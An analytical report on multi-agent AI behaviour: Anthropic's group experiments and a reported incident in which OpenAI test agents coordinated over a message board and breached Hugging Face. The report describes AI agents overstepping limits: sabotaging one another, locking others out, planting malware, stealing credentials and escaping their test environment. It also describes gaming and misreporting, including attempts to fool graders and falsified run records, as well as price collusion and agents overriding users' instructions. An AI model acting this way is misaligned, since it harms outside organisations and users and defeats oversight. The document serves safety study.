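Most people learn about the Village from selected episodes, and the organisers say they can examine only a fraction of the record. The summaries are not fully reliable either. Claude wrote in AI Digest's timeline that the charities sent no responses during the poverty goal, but Tekofsky describes two refusals from Heifer. In August, the organisers wrote that their observations had left them less surprised than most people by the attack on Hugging Face, but they admitted to picking the observations that matched it in hindsight. They had also not seen the Village's agents resort to desperate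 strategies when given impossible tasks.

A control group would show whether the agents gained anything from working together. The organisers have given a few of the Village's goals to a single agent, which typically did about as well as the whole group. The comparison was informal, but it agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that teams did no better on average than one agent. AI Digest has released more than a year of transcripts to researchers, who could check every claim of success against what the agent had done, then estimate how often such claims were false and whether newer models make fewer false claims.

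## Anthropic's experiments with groups of Claude agents

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team published *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* on 13 August 2026. It describes experiments that are more controlled than the AI Village. In these experiments, several copies of one Claude model face the same situation, sometimes hundreds of times. The oldest models the team tested were Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and the newer ones included Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

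### A shared search for security flaws

Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instruction to find security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer) and access to a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which were valid and new. For comparison, other agents worked independently, each on a section of code that Anthropic had chosen.

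With Mythos Preview, the coordinated group found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, while the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The group's rate was 9.9 vulnerabilities per million tokens, about three times the independent agents' 3.2. But roughly half of the group's findings were outside the core directories that Anthropic had told the independent agents to search. Within those directories, the group found about 133 vulnerabilities, or 4.9 per million tokens. Anthropic considers this comparable to the independent agents' rate, and chance could explain the remaining gap because the independent agents found so few.

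The two methods performed similarly when searching the same code because many vulnerabilities are each confined to one place. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that independent agents that each scan a section can find such flaws without help. The coordinated group gained more from being free to search wherever flaws seemed easiest to find. Its agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. However, Anthropic did not test independent agents that could choose where to look, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from the forum and how much from that freedom.

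Anthropic calls the two methods largely complementary because only 12 findings overlapped, but the independent agents added just nine vulnerabilities to the group's 266. The group kept finding new ones at a roughly constant rate, so another 6.5 million tokens would have given it about 64 more.

Anderson, who works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, expects coordination to help more in a real attack. Many agents working at once can do more before the defenders respond, and one agent can tell another what kind of flaw to look for, which makes it easier to combine several flaws.

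### Building a game without getting in the way

Programmers who work on the same product depend on one another, whereas one agent's missed vulnerability doesn't spoil another agent's search. To test this kind of teamwork, Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game for web browsers. It told some groups only to form teams. It gave others a list of roles, such as programming and play testing, or a chief executive agent whose assignments the rest were supposed to follow.

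The games were bad under all three arrangements: their interfaces were baffling and their pace did not suit human players. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a critical essay on the study, argues that the chief executive was only a role described in text, with no power to cancel work or control budgets. If so, the result is weak evidence against using an orchestrator that controls which tasks the other agents receive.

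Anthropic compared the models using two measures. The merge rate is the share of an agent group's pull requests that ended up in the main version of the program. Code sharing measures how much an agent works in files that others also write. For each file, Anthropic takes the proportion of code written by other agents, then averages across files, giving more weight to those in which the agent wrote a larger proportion itself. If an agent wrote a share s of each file, its score is:

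code sharing = Σ s(1 − s) / Σ s

An agent that wrote all of one file and a fifth of another scores (0 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 1.2, or 0.13. An agent that wrote a tenth of each of several files scores 0.9.

In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but both merged few of them. The agents worked in the same files, so their changes often conflicted, and they then abandoned them. Their merge rate fell steeply as the groups grew. This is unsurprising, since 10 agents form 45 pairs whose edits might conflict, and 80 agents form 3,160.

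Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, mainly because each agent kept almost entirely to its own files. Working in separate files prevents agents from overwriting each other's lines, but it doesn't ensure that the parts fit together, which was Yan's objection to parallel coding agents. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with more shared work, and its code sharing was high only compared with the other models. Every group made a poor game, so the experiment doesn't show that sharing more code leads to better software.

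### Copies that make the same choice

The agents often made the same choices even when they had many options. In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 created a branch (a separate line of work in a repository) called "mvp-game-loop". In a fiction workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked another group to create something impressive, more than half the agents built either a compiler that could compile itself or a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light). Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to one another.

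Anthropic attributes this to the similarity of agents that share a model, a harness and nearly the same context. Such agents are prone to correlated failure, and here they made similar choices even when there was no single right answer.

Such similarity can do damage when agents share a scarce resource. In one experiment, agents managed queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up background programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests but got only 117 jobs accepted. Similarity was probably not the only cause, because once some agents flood a queue, even an agent with different habits has a reason to send more requests.

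Anthropic suggests a forum where agents can agree on rules, but acknowledges that this depends on their willingness to cooperate. Communication did not help when its agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do badly if everyone does. The agents settled on the same strategy and all betrayed one another at once.

A simulation run outside Anthropic suggests that conformity varies between developers' models. Fortune (2026) reports that a population of Claude agents approved proposals 98% of the time over 15 days, while populations of Gemini or Grok agents agreed about 55–85% of the time. A mixed population disagreed most. The Gemini and Grok populations each consisted of copies of a single model too, so running copies of one model doesn't always produce near-unanimity.

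### Price collusion with and without a private channel

Three to eight agents played a pricing game as rival sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit and each paying the same wholesale price of 10. In the standard version, known as Bertrand competition, buyers choose the cheapest seller, so rivals undercut one another until the price is close to cost.

Repeated rounds give sellers a reason to cooperate. Suppose four sellers charge 15 and split 100 sales a round, earning 125 each. A seller that charges 14.99 takes all 100 sales and earns 499. If the others then cut their prices to 10, which is what each unit costs them, nobody earns anything in later rounds. The seller would have earned more, 500, by keeping to 15 for four rounds.

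When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

Anthropic then removed all direct communication, and the agents matched prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but equal prices alone don't prove it, since strong competition would also push sellers towards the same price. A price well above 10 would be stronger evidence, but Anthropic doesn't report how high prices stayed in this version. If they did stay high, banning private messages would not prevent collusion, and a regulator would have no written agreement to use as evidence.

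Anderson describes how Claude formed cartels, lied and threatened rivals in Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses. Anthropic traced this behaviour to training Claude to do business tasks and resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared after Anthropic removed that training from Opus 4.8.

### A lying scout and an ignored fact

Another experiment looked at how an agent decides whom to believe. The agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it couldn't observe. It relied on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict the honest scouts' reports.

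Anthropic compared the agent with two simple rules, one to trust everyone and the other to ignore the liar as soon as contradictions exposed it. Newer models came closer to the second rule. On the route task, Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy as one scout lied more often, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. This deception was fairly easy to catch because the three honest scouts could outvote the liar. Several scouts telling the same lie would have been harder to detect.

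A related experiment tested whether a group would listen to one member with decisive evidence. Four agents discussed a choice between two options, for example in hiring or buying property, then voted. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but individual agents also held facts that together favoured the right one. Over 400 episodes per model, Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running on other models did so only 17–36% of the time, less than the 50% expected from chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the difficulty was in sharing and weighing the evidence. Human groups make the same mistake, often discussing what everyone knows and leaving out what only one person knows.

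Agents that trusted the lying scout needed to be more sceptical, while groups that ignored a decisive fact needed to take one member more seriously. Anthropic concludes that simply making models more or less trusting would fix one problem and worsen the other.

Agents can avoid some of this difficulty when claims are easy to check. Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, asked groups of three agents to repair software, but a faulty test that they were told not to change made the repair impossible. Some groups used only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and others combined it with Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The agents usually verified claims that others posted on their shared message board before acting on them. They could inspect the code and run tests, whereas Anthropic's listener had only the scouts' reports.

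### Three agents, one program, three languages

Anthropic based one experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use, though it gives no details of that case. Three copies of the same model, each on its own machine, worked on a Python server program that ran on a fourth machine. One copy was instructed to migrate the program to Rust, another to Go, and the third to TypeScript. At first, none of them knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model and watched each one for four hours. The agents had administrator rights on the shared machine, so any of them could take away the others' access.

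When the models found that someone had replaced their work with a version in another language, all of them quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, although a colleague might just have had different instructions. They began to protect their own versions and sabotage the others'. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down rival versions, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's. The sabotage became more aggressive over time and included self-replicating malware.

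Some agents considered the harm they might do. A Mythos Preview agent noted that revoking the others' access was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed this against the risk that the conflict might leave the server unusable. Automation made the conflict harder to stop, because a program that shuts down a rival's work keeps running after the agent that wrote it has moved on. The program would also look like continuing hostility to the other agents.

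Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups:

| Ending | What happened |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out |
| Passivity | All but one agent refused to take further part |
| Truce | All the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict |
| Not settled | The conflict had no resolution within the four hours |

Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Hyrax, a software vendor, puts the share that ended by force at 61% for Sonnet 4.6 and 60% for Opus 4.6. It presumably read those figures from Anthropic's chart, so they may be slightly off. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. Mythos 5 reached a truce in about 118 of 120 runs (98%).

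In many of the truces, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile aims. They apologised in messages attached to their code, removed the malicious programs, explained the conflict and asked for a person to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had acted with integrity, while it had "behaved badly with the cloaked daemon" (a disguised background program).

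The 98% truce rate overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because it describes only how the runs ended. Anthropic's count of truces includes runs in which an agent locked the others out, then restored their access and agreed to a truce. On a real company's server, a lockout could interrupt a service or stop an engineer from fixing an urgent fault, and a later apology would not undo the harm. The share of runs in which no agent locked out another would be a better measure of restraint, but Anthropic does not give it.

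### Capability without cooperation

Anthropic concludes from these runs that models better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating. A more capable model may use force sooner because it can carry out a lockout more quickly. The other experiments give this view some support. In the bug search, the group running on Mythos Preview found more than six times as many vulnerabilities as the one running on Opus 4.8. But both models avoided shared files when building games, while Sonnet 5, from Anthropic's smaller Sonnet line, worked more successfully with others' code.

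However, newer models usually did better in these experiments, and Mythos 5 did best at handling the lying scout, using private facts and reaching truces. The evidence therefore doesn't show that capable models are generally less cooperative. It better supports the narrower conclusion that a large gain in capability doesn't guarantee an equal gain in cooperation.

Anthropic thinks successful coordination depends partly on whether a model considers how others will understand and respond to its actions. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do this. Coordination also depends on whether the model stops when its instructions conflict with someone else's. Stopping is harder to train, because users want agents that overcome obstacles without asking for help. An agent that stops at every obstacle would be useless for long tasks, but one that never stops may treat another user's work as an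 obstacle.

### Peace at the users' expense

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled their conflict with a tournament. They agreed to compare how well the program performed in each language and let the winner take over the server. In Anthropic's example, the Rust agent expected Rust to win. It considered which performance measures would probably favour Rust but look neutral to the others, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". After losing, the Go and TypeScript agents gave the Rust agent control of the code and abandoned their own users' instructions.

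The essay *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* objects that an agreement among agents dropped two of the three users' requirements. That is true, but the program could end up in only one language, so two users were bound to be disappointed. The more serious fault is that the agents made the decision themselves, using a standard that none of the users had chosen. A team might prefer TypeScript because its engineers already know it, and even an honest tournament based on performance would ignore that reason.

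The tournament was still much better than sabotage. It stopped the damage and produced evidence that the users might have found useful. I would have few objections if the agents had proposed it to the users and waited for an answer. They had already discovered that the users' instructions were incompatible, which was what the users most needed to know.

This failure could also be harder to notice than a lockout. An operator reading the final records would see a polite agreement, test results and a finished migration. A monitor searching for malicious code or disabled accounts would find nothing wrong with the tournament itself. To catch the problem, someone would have to compare the result with what each user had asked for.

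### Would other agents behave the same way?

These percentages don't measure how often agents fight in ordinary use. Anthropic deliberately gave the three agents incompatible tasks and administrator rights, and the critical essay argues that those conditions rarely occur together. Security practitioners quoted in TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* were less surprised. One called conflict a foreseeable result of giving autonomous systems competing objectives and the means to act, though several of the practitioners run companies that sell security products.

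Excessive permissions may be common. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, argues that organisations usually grant permissions by role but assign work by task, so an agent can often change things that belong to someone else's job. Kanchi tested eight models from several developers in simulations where two copies of a model shared a system. Each copy had a written assignment, but the software also let it interfere with the other's work.

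In a controlled comparison of three of the models, no agent interfered unless the prompt listed the other agent's resources among its possible targets, even though agents always had the tool they needed to interfere. When the prompt listed them, stated the benefit of interfering and rewarded the agent for beating its rival, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 episodes, DeepSeek V3.2 in 48 and GLM-5 in 18. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never interfered in 100 episodes of the same kind of test.

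This is the closest outside test of the conflict Anthropic observed, but it isn't a replication, because Kanchi's agents had assignments that were compatible in principle and didn't have to discover each other by finding their work damaged. The results suggest that newer Claude models may be more restrained, and that small changes in how a system presents an agent's options can greatly affect what it does. They also show that models other than Claude interfere with each other.

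In a simulated queue of security incidents, Kanchi added software that blocked any action affecting the other agent's incident. An agent could still jump the queue by exaggerating the severity of its own incident. As in the tournament, this left no sign of an attack on another agent.

Different models might also respond differently to the same dispute. In some of Zhang's tests with single agents, the agent received an unverified claim that someone had authorised a forbidden edit. Claude Fable 5.1 never made the edit. GPT-5.6 Sol made it in two of seven runs when it had unrestricted tools and strict instructions. Those samples are tiny, but they are a reason not to assume that the other parties to a truce would react like another copy of Claude. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to have more varied backgrounds and not all to be Claude.

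Another limitation is that Anthropic studied its own models, chose the tasks and decided which episodes to quote. Many of the findings are unflattering, so there is little sign that it hid the models' faults, but outsiders can't check how typical the examples are. Some results, including the 2.4 million queue requests, come from a single run. According to the critical essay, Anthropic released no formal paper, appendix or code with the study.

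Independent researchers could learn more by rebuilding the experiments. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) describes a second researcher who rebuilt a different multi-agent experiment from a written protocol, then released the code and outcome files. The most useful new version of the migration dispute experiment would put agents from different developers on the same server, give them only the permissions they need, and record every lockout as well as the final outcome. Developers could also run such tests before releasing a model. Anderson found few multi-agent evaluations in the system cards that accompany new models, apart from Vending Bench Arena and some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5.

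## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had intended these agents to work separately, whereas Anthropic had formed its groups of agents on purpose. The OpenAI agents became a swarm, a large group of agents that coordinate without a fixed hierarchy set by people.

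Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers the events, the damage and the company's view of the causes. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs how the agents organised themselves. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

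### Warnings from May to July

The first signs appeared during training. On 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on online files, although the agent had no internet access. The agent tried to reach the internet through an internal service that supplied agents with software packages. It failed but left a file there. Four days later, another agent was missing a database file it needed. It reasoned that some other agent might have the file, so it left a note in the same service asking others to upload it. From 13 May, other agents found such notes and wrote their own, using the service as a message board.

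On 26 May, agents used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access. On 26 June, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym gained administrator control of the service. A security alert the next day led responders to the test and the message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

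By 4 July, agents were using the service so heavily that it went down. Responders then discovered the takeover and rebuilt the service, which erased the messages. They also closed the route the agents had used to gain control. According to OpenAI, its incident response leaders did not yet recognise the significance of the message board. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

### From a request for help to an attack

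ExploitGym gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent has to use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it has broken in. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with enough budget to run for days. About 95% of the agents that took part in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

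Some tasks were impossible because the specified weakness could not yield the flag. On 8 July, an agent with one of these tasks, calling itself PHASEONE10841, noticed traces of other agents in the rebuilt service and posted a request for ideas. When another agent found the board, it reasoned, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Three hours after the first post, 53 agents had written 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

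The agents soon learned to work out any task's flag without breaking in. However, they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated grader would check the record of each run and reject any flag obtained improperly. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have scored full marks by submitting the flags. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to deceive the grader they expected.

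Some agents hoped that private datasets on Hugging Face would contain records of earlier test runs and reveal how the grading worked. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed publicly, and it posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose files that included the company's own credentials. That afternoon, another agent ran commands on one of Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours, the agents went from that server to administrator access in several parts of Hugging Face's systems.

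At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, and the investigators do not know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about later agents led OpenAI's responders back to ExploitGym, and on 20 July they found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced after the attack. OpenAI publicly disclosed its agents' role on 21 July.

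### How one agent became coordinator

The agent that did most to organise the early work arrived about ten hours after the board began. It had the same impossible task as PHASEONE10841 and much more of its budget left. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects so that the research could continue. The new agent, whose full name OpenAI redacted, took up the work and reasoned that it should build a way to delegate and "not own everything". Nobody had appointed it, and other agents did not have to accept its assignments.

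The coordinator set agents to work on replacing the target programs with easier ones, altering the records of what agents had done, and interfering with the grading. It sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 20% of all assignments on the board came from it on 9 July, falling to about 5% by 11 July.

Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it to others. In a random sample of 30 runs, 9 had received work that traced back to this one agent. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be from 15% to 50%. Even 15% would be about 180 of the 1,200 agents on the board.

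For example, the agents ran a project to learn how the grading worked. The coordinator read reports of early experiments by other agents and put a series of agents in charge of continuing them. Those agents recruited volunteers that had nearly used up their budgets. When one volunteer looked especially promising, a dozen or more agents sent it code and suggestions. Its experiment revealed a small detail of the grading process, which later agents used to plan their own attempts.

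Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face. An agent called MARB051 set up a place on the board to organise it. JAN183411, the first agent to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, then did much of the coordination and assigned agents to separate parts of the job. The earlier coordinator sent a few assignments and apparently lost interest when the attack revealed nothing about its own target. Agents seem to have followed whichever agent had the most useful result at the time. If so, stopping the earlier coordinator on 10 July would probably not have prevented the attack.

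This group of agents managed more than two earlier accounts would suggest. Yan, at Cognition, had called unstructured swarms mostly a distraction, and Cursor's early agents of equal rank had avoided hard problems. This group ran experiments that no single agent could have run, because the results arrived after the agent running them had finished. But it never found a general way to fool the grader in the period that Wijk and colleagues examined, and the researchers could not determine how much of the coordination helped and how much was wasted effort.

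### The rules agents made

Hundreds of agents changing the same files could easily have destroyed one another's work, as Sumner's agents did within minutes when they began translating Bun. The agents on the board developed rules to prevent this. A shared item could have an owner, and an agent could announce a "HOLD" to ask others to leave something alone or a "VETO" to block a plan.

In one team, agent B owned a modified program that the others needed, and only B was allowed to save changes to it. The program disappeared, and B did not respond. Agent D had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only B could save changes. D looked at how the team had handled an earlier emergency, announced a countdown, and restored the program when nobody objected. B later returned and thanked D for taking over.

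Other agents followed the rules only in form. One proposed a riskier action, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite its HOLD, and prepared to change it back and post a VETO.

On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and triggered an action that nobody wanted. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically so that others could confirm who wrote them. At least 19 agents did so, sending 429 signed messages that day. But one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

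The agents copied conventions from one another. One agent created a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody wrote to it. Five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and others copied it. Agents that OpenAI started after 13 July rediscovered the board and also began using signatures, so a practice could outlast the agents that invented it.

### Agents that gave up their own runs

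Some experiments could ruin the run of the agent that tried them. In one early case, an agent volunteered to force its own computer to reset so others could learn whether a reset was useful. It never reported back. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

Recruiters sometimes put volunteers under pressure. One agent promised to take down its own target program to see whether an easier one would replace it, but later tried to delay for two hours. A second agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that the result would save hundreds of others. In its reasoning, the volunteer was reluctant to throw away its remaining budget, but it apparently decided to go ahead because fairness and the benefit to the group mattered more.

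Many volunteers thought they had less to lose than this suggests. Agents that had improperly seen their flag called themselves "poisoned" and expected the grader to disqualify them whatever they did next. One such agent still had a very large budget and worried about wasting it. Other agents told it to go ahead, and it concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It was wrong about the grader, so it was giving up a run that could still have succeeded.

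Not every agent put the group first. The agent that invented one kind of risky experiment dismantled its own version minutes before submitting its answer, because it judged that the danger to its score outweighed what the others would learn. But Wijk and colleagues saw no agents that used the others' findings while holding back their own effort. Agents shared discoveries freely, and several passed on their notes when their runs were about to end.

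### Why they joined the attack

By the afternoon of 11 July, most of the traffic on the board was about Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been active there for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it, though some may have done so only briefly. Copies of one model are prone to this kind of correlated failure. An operator who expected one agent in ten to misbehave would have planned for about 50 attackers.

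Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Learn about the grader or get access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of earlier runs | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore an opportunity | 44 |
| Follow an assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
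| Reset a target program | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail, but the differences in how often they appear are large. Only a quarter of the agents mentioned an assignment, so most seem to have joined without direct orders. Almost all hoped to learn something about the grader. Many had no clear idea how Hugging Face would help and expected only to find something interesting.

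The attack on Hugging Face was mainly a search for information, and there is little sign that the agents meant it to conceal anything from people. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which relays a report in Fortune, describes the attack as an attempt to hide cheating. That description roughly fits the larger project, which aimed to make improper solutions look legitimate.

In the sample that the investigators checked, agents often acknowledged that what they were doing was outside their assignment, and none concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent gave its reasons for continuing anyway: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

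### Few refusals and no alarm

A few agents held back. One looked at the files that another agent had uploaded to Hugging Face, judged them malicious and decided to stay away. Another had a credential that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. It decided not to because of the ethical risk, but kept using its other stolen credentials.

In another case, an agent found that it could send email from a machine it had broken into, and considered emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access. It asked the board for consent first. The agent that vetoed the email called it social engineering (manipulating a person to get around security). The same agent had posted the stolen credentials and first got Hugging Face's servers to disclose files, so it was much stricter about deceiving a person than about breaking into a company.

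No agent tried to alert a human. Wijk and colleagues searched all of their roughly 1,300 records of agent runs and found only between three and six in which an agent considered it. Some of these agents decided that reporting was not their task. Others thought they had no way to do it, though they did not look for one. After recognising a serious breach, one reasoned, "We can notify? No user". Some reported problems to the message board instead and treated the other agents there as the authority.

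A simple reporting channel might have helped the few agents that were looking for one, but it would have made little difference to the hundreds that never raised the question.

Agents also falsified some records of their own actions. The investigators found clear evidence of this in at least 96 runs, about 7% of the total. All of these cases were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the grader. Their reasoning rarely mentioned hiding from people. The clearest exceptions were changes to Hugging Face's files that agents labelled as harmless diagnostics or tests.

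### What caused it

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier and says it required an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew agents away from their goal. The evidence is stronger for some of these causes than for others.

It is well established that impossible tasks played a role. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests. These make up 22% of the collection but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up as a task that some model had solved. Part of this difference may arise because agents stop when they solve their task, so those that cannot solve it have more time to find the board. Impossible tasks also cannot be a sufficient cause, because the AI Village's organisers had not seen them drive their agents to desperate strategies.

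Persistence is also part of the explanation. OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the board. It also found that the internal model's training had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program by observing its outputs instead obtained the original, copied it and was rewarded. This kind of cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the model. In one of those runs, attempts to probe systems outside the task also became more common.

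OpenAI carried out this review itself. Wijk and colleagues did not check the findings, because how the behaviour arose in training was outside their investigation. An experiment by Anthropic makes the findings more credible. According to Financiarul, Anthropic repeatedly rewarded a model for using known shortcuts, and the model then became more willing to break rules in new simulations. In one hacking exercise, it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the right answers.

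Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors found that the July test gave an agent the same failing grade whether it admitted defeat or got caught cheating, according to Financiarul. An agent with an impossible task had nothing to lose by trying to cheat. Knox thinks this was probably one of the causes, and the agents' reasoning supports his view, since many of them expected to fail anyway. However, a test score does not by itself train the model that takes the test. The scoring could have influenced these agents only if they reasoned about it, or if similar scoring during training had already taught them that cheating was worth trying.

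Why they worked together is less certain. OpenAI trains its models to divide jobs among subagents, which exchange messages through an official tool, and it believes this habit carried over to unofficial channels. During training, agents sometimes left notes in shared systems, and others found them and replied. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level over one training run, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the rise could also have happened because the model was getting better at finding any advantage. Training a similar model without the subagent tool and giving it the same tasks would help to separate the two explanations.

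The agents ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. In preliminary experiments after the incident, it added the instructions and software from its products, and the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold. It also found that a second model reviewing each risky action would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These results suggest that the usual safeguards would have prevented much of the harm, but they do not explain where the behaviour came from. A swarm of agents can also look for weaknesses in a safeguard.

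The missed alerts are also well documented, and OpenAI had no incentive to invent them. Staff saw the message board in late May and again in late June. In early July, responders found that agents had taken over the shared service. Tests restarted two days later with a rebuilt service, but agents could still use it to exchange messages. OpenAI accepts that some early signs could have led to an earlier response.

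OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That would help only if the people paged stopped the test. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to the message board but let the run continue. OpenAI now expects teams to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This addresses the failure to stop a run more directly than better detection does.

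### How far to trust the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free use of its models. Their main findings cover 7 to 13 July. Their scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI selected the first set of about 285 records, which contained only about 30% of the agents' activity related to the attack. The investigators asked for a fuller set and received it on their third visit. To test whether it was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They found the exact action that produced each of 93 messages and could link most of the others to a likely author. This is good evidence that little was missing, at least for that week.

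OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30. The investigators say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They also disclose that wanting companies to keep inviting outside researchers affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their findings, but they could have written a harsher report on the same evidence.

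The most serious limitation is that the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, because many of the records run to millions of tokens. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, such as overlooking a large amount of data for an early chart. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was deceptive. When the investigators had a second agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

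The dates and message counts come from stored data that people can check, but the labels for agents' motives and the conclusion that agents rarely tried to deceive people depend much more on the model's judgment. The investigators saw no instance of GPT-5.6 Sol misleading them, but they could not rule it out. Having another company's model read a sample of the same records would be a useful check.

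### Claude agents in a British test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a related case in August 2026. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 coordinated across separate test runs and pressed a software maintainer to accept malicious code. The way OpenAI trained one research model therefore can't be the whole cause. Financiarul also relays Fortune's count of more than 100 incidents in which leading developers' agents left the environments meant to contain them and attacked outside organisations. The count is second-hand, but it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of its own case as an outlier.

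The British case was worse in one respect, because its agents pressured a person. OpenAI's agents had considered approaching a dataset's owner but vetoed the idea. The comparison also makes Mythos 5's good results in Anthropic's experiments less reassuring, because agents that cooperate well with one another can still treat outsiders badly.

Both cases affect what a test can measure. Evaluators usually treat each run as a separate measurement of what a model can do. If agents in different runs share discoveries, a success may depend on work from hundreds of other runs, and the score no longer measures a single agent's ability.

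### The damage and what followed

OpenAI reports that its agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to one cluster of machines and created a highly privileged program in another cluster. They downloaded four private code repositories, some private datasets, and credentials for the company's cloud accounts, internal network and messaging system. They also modified a private repository and opened a request to merge the change, but it never reached Hugging Face's live service.

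Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf has since said that the attackers stole no critical data, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. Whether that is true depends on what counts as critical, because private source code and working passwords are valuable to an attacker even if the company replaced the passwords in time and its users came to no harm.

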